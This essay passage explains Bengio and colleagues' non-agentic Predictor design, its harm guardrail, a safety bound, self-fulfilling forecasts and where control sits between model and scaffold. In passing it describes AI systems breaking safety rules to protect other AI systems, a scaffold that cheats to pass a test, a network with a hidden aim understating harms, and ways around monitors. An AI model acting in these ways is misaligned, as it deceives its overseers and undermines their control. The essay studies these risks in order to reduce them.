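ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.003, the left side is about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

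The same guardrail can check an agent's actions. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits that people set in advance. The test assumes that withholding is the safe option, so it would need changes for an answer such as a gas leak warning, which is dangerous to withhold.

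### What the safety bound says

A network that only approximates the posterior might still be dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a Predictor dangerous if all its answers together, after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. Its main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

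The paper defines R by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million at any point in training.

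The proof is short. The dangerous share in every band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, severe harm results only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

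In the paper, this figure serves only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In reality, one blind spot could cause most of the errors at once. If one Predictor in 1,000 consistently missed slow changes in users' moods, R could be nearer to 0.001 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper's appendix, its estimate can similarly collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary greatly with little effect on its loss.

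The argument for a small C is that training does not reward harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The paper suggests testing its claims by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none would not prove it.

Even with a small C and R, the theorem covers only danger that arises within the Predictor. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, several Predictors interacting, and agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a hazard that isn't evident in the data would not count.

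The paper's argument needs a further assumption about long series of answers. With α at 0.5, ten answers that each added 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would all pass the check, but if their effects added up, they would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.05. So the designers would have to show that the whole series was acceptable, as well as each answer.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

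A system that only publishes predictions can still affect the world, because people act on them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that Google Maps changes traffic patterns when many drivers follow its directions, and can make driving in an area worse.

Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail within a year. A low figure reassures savers, while a high one makes them withdraw their money. Suppose also that forecasts of 5, 50 and 95 per cent would each come true once published. If the forecast is p and the bank then fails with probability p, the expected squared error is

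p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This gives 0.0475 for a forecast of 5 per cent, 0.25 for 50 per cent and 0.0475 for 95 per cent. All three forecasts are correct, but the error at 50 per cent is more than five times as large because the outcome is harder to guess. If developers reward the predictor for its accuracy after publication, training can push its forecasts away from 50 per cent. The score is also the same at 5 and 95 per cent, so it does not favour the forecast that saves the bank.

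Training on fixed data removes this reward, because the outcomes have already happened and a forecast made during training can't change them. The Predictor can learn from past cases how savers react to forecasts, but it isn't rewarded for causing a reaction. The design also treats publication as an intervention, as it does to prevent self-delusion, so the Predictor doesn't use its own published figure as evidence about the bank's earlier finances.

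In the 2026 design, the scaffold still has to decide which figure to publish. It looks for one that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. The bank example has three such figures, so the scaffold chooses among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. This rule would pick 5 per cent, which seems sensible. But the choice largely determines whether the bank survives, so some of the power to steer events has moved from the Predictor to the scaffold.

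Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the Predictor didn't exist or couldn't affect the world. This avoids the circularity, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. They also suggest withholding forecasts that would influence events in unacceptable ways, such as one that could swing an election.

A company can also reintroduce the reward through the way it chooses its models. If it keeps whichever version forecast best after release, it favors versions whose forecasts became more accurate because they were published, even if each version learned only from fixed data. The design forbids choosing models this way, so its safety depends partly on the company following that rule for years.

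The 2026 paper also tries to define the absence of such incentives mathematically. Roughly, if two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one toy example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and any published forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true. A Predictor that itself meets the condition can't steer the number to +10 from every starting point, because any pull towards +10 on one side requires an equal pull towards −10 on the other. But it can still steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The paper says the condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

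### Predicting agents without copying their aims

Most text comes from people with aims of their own, and a network trained to predict it may reproduce those aims. Gwern considered a related worry about tools mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict, imitated agents so well. Lu and Bengio think imitation could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's goal, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

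They reply that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of continuing it. Suppose the data include a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off. The robot's plea is recorded as words an author wrote, and the Predictor has to work out why the author wrote them. If an engineer later asks whether switching off a real machine would cause harm, what a fictional robot would say should have little influence on the answer, because the question is about the real machine.

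This works only if the Predictor keeps questions about facts separate from questions about what people say, even in subjects where its data contain few direct measurements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that it will, because one fact can explain many statements. If a drug causes headaches, for example, that one fact explains patients' complaints, doctors' notes and printed warnings in several languages. The paper treats the argument as an assumption that developers must test, for instance by asking the Predictor the same question in different words and languages. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model.

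The network could still have a hidden aim, and might produce sensible explanations while understating the probability of certain harms. The design makes this harder by requiring explanations in words, with probabilities that are consistent with one another. According to the paper, though, beliefs the network can't express in words might escape these checks.

The paper also claims that an accurate Predictor would keep enough information to serve as an ordinary next-token predictor. This would help it match what language models can do, but it would also make imitation possible again. A program could repeatedly query the Predictor for the next word a particular person would write, and so produce text that expresses that person's aims.

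### From a predictor back to an agent

A scaffold can also turn an honest predictor into an agent directly. For each available action, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely the goal is if the system takes that action. It then carries out the action that makes the goal most likely, adds the result to its records and repeats the process. The 2026 paper accepts that such a system may be an agent even though the Predictor isn't, and leaves the safety of these scaffolds to future work.

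An advantage of this arrangement is that the goal is in code that people can read, not somewhere in the network's parameters. But the goal can still be a bad one. For example, a scaffold that maximises the chance of passing a test may select actions that cheat, unless the guardrail covers the harm that cheating causes. A narrow list of harms could easily have missed the route that agents took in the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who controls the scaffold can also remove the guardrail.

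Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several. Their design also limits the agent's tools and permissions, uses independent checks, and copies records of the agent's activity through a one-way channel to a monitor the agent can't alter.

It is unclear whether a Predictor could compete with systems trained to act. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery doesn't require agents trained by reinforcement learning, because a program can use predictions to design experiments. This partly answers Gwern's argument about data, since the program can choose the most informative experiment and add the result to the next dataset. But the Predictor's parameters change only in the next training run, while reinforcement learning updates an agent after each round of attempts.

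The ban on rewarding consequences also excludes some training that has worked well, such as reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks. The 2026 paper argues that a Predictor could in principle match a language model's predictive ability with the same data and computation, but it does not test this, so any loss of ability is unknown. Companies may adopt a Predictor sooner as a guardrail, because they could add it to their existing agents instead of waiting for a person to approve every action.

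### Three places to put control

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares designs by where they put control, meaning decisions such as which tools to use, what to remember, when to stop and how to recover from a mistake. The "cut" is the boundary between a trained model and its scaffold, named after Descartes' division between mind and body.

In bounded services, people and institutions keep the authority to act. Cartesian agents, in the paper's terms, are models with separate scaffolds, like most of the agents described so far. Integrated agents learn much more of the control themselves.

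| Design | Autonomy | Robustness | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Low: people decide and act | Depends on good advice and on people's ability to judge it | People keep formal control, but may come to rely on the system too much |
| Agents with a separate controller | Medium: the model chooses within the scaffold's limits | Sensitive to small changes in the scaffold; errors can build up over long jobs | Developers can record, restrict and block actions |
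| Integrated agents | High: the trained system handles most control | Could be better, if the system learns to recover from its own mistakes | Fewer outside points at which to check or stop it |

The paper classifies Scientist AI as a bounded service. This is accurate when a scientist reads the answers and decides what to do. If a program executes every action that passes the guardrail, the system becomes an agent with an unusually strict controller.

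Bounded services also give people less control than they appear to. A system that can't act can still influence which options people consider and how they rank them, and people who nearly always accept its advice may stop checking it.

Changing only the scaffold raised scores considerably in the SWE-agent experiments and in ARC Prize's test of Astra, which is good evidence that separate controllers make agents sensitive to the scaffold's details. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* identifies this as a safety problem, because a small repair to a scaffold may let an agent use abilities that earlier tests missed.

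The evidence that integrated agents would be more robust is much weaker. The paper cites MuZero and robot control systems, but acknowledges that such designs need a lot of data and engineering and are harder to make work in open-ended settings. It presents their greater robustness as a hypothesis.

Even so, the paper predicts that agents with separate controllers will become more integrated. Reinforcement learning on tool use teaches a model when to call a tool, when to stop and how to recover from errors, all of which used to be set by rules in the scaffold. Codex's experimental notes, which the model writes for itself, are a small example. An agent that makes these decisions well should depend less on its scaffold, but outsiders can then inspect or block fewer of its decisions. A scaffold can still deny the agent access to a tool, but it can't ensure that the model interprets instructions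 as people intended. The paper predicts that this integration will continue unless people deliberately resist it, and the economic pressures that Gwern described make resistance costly.
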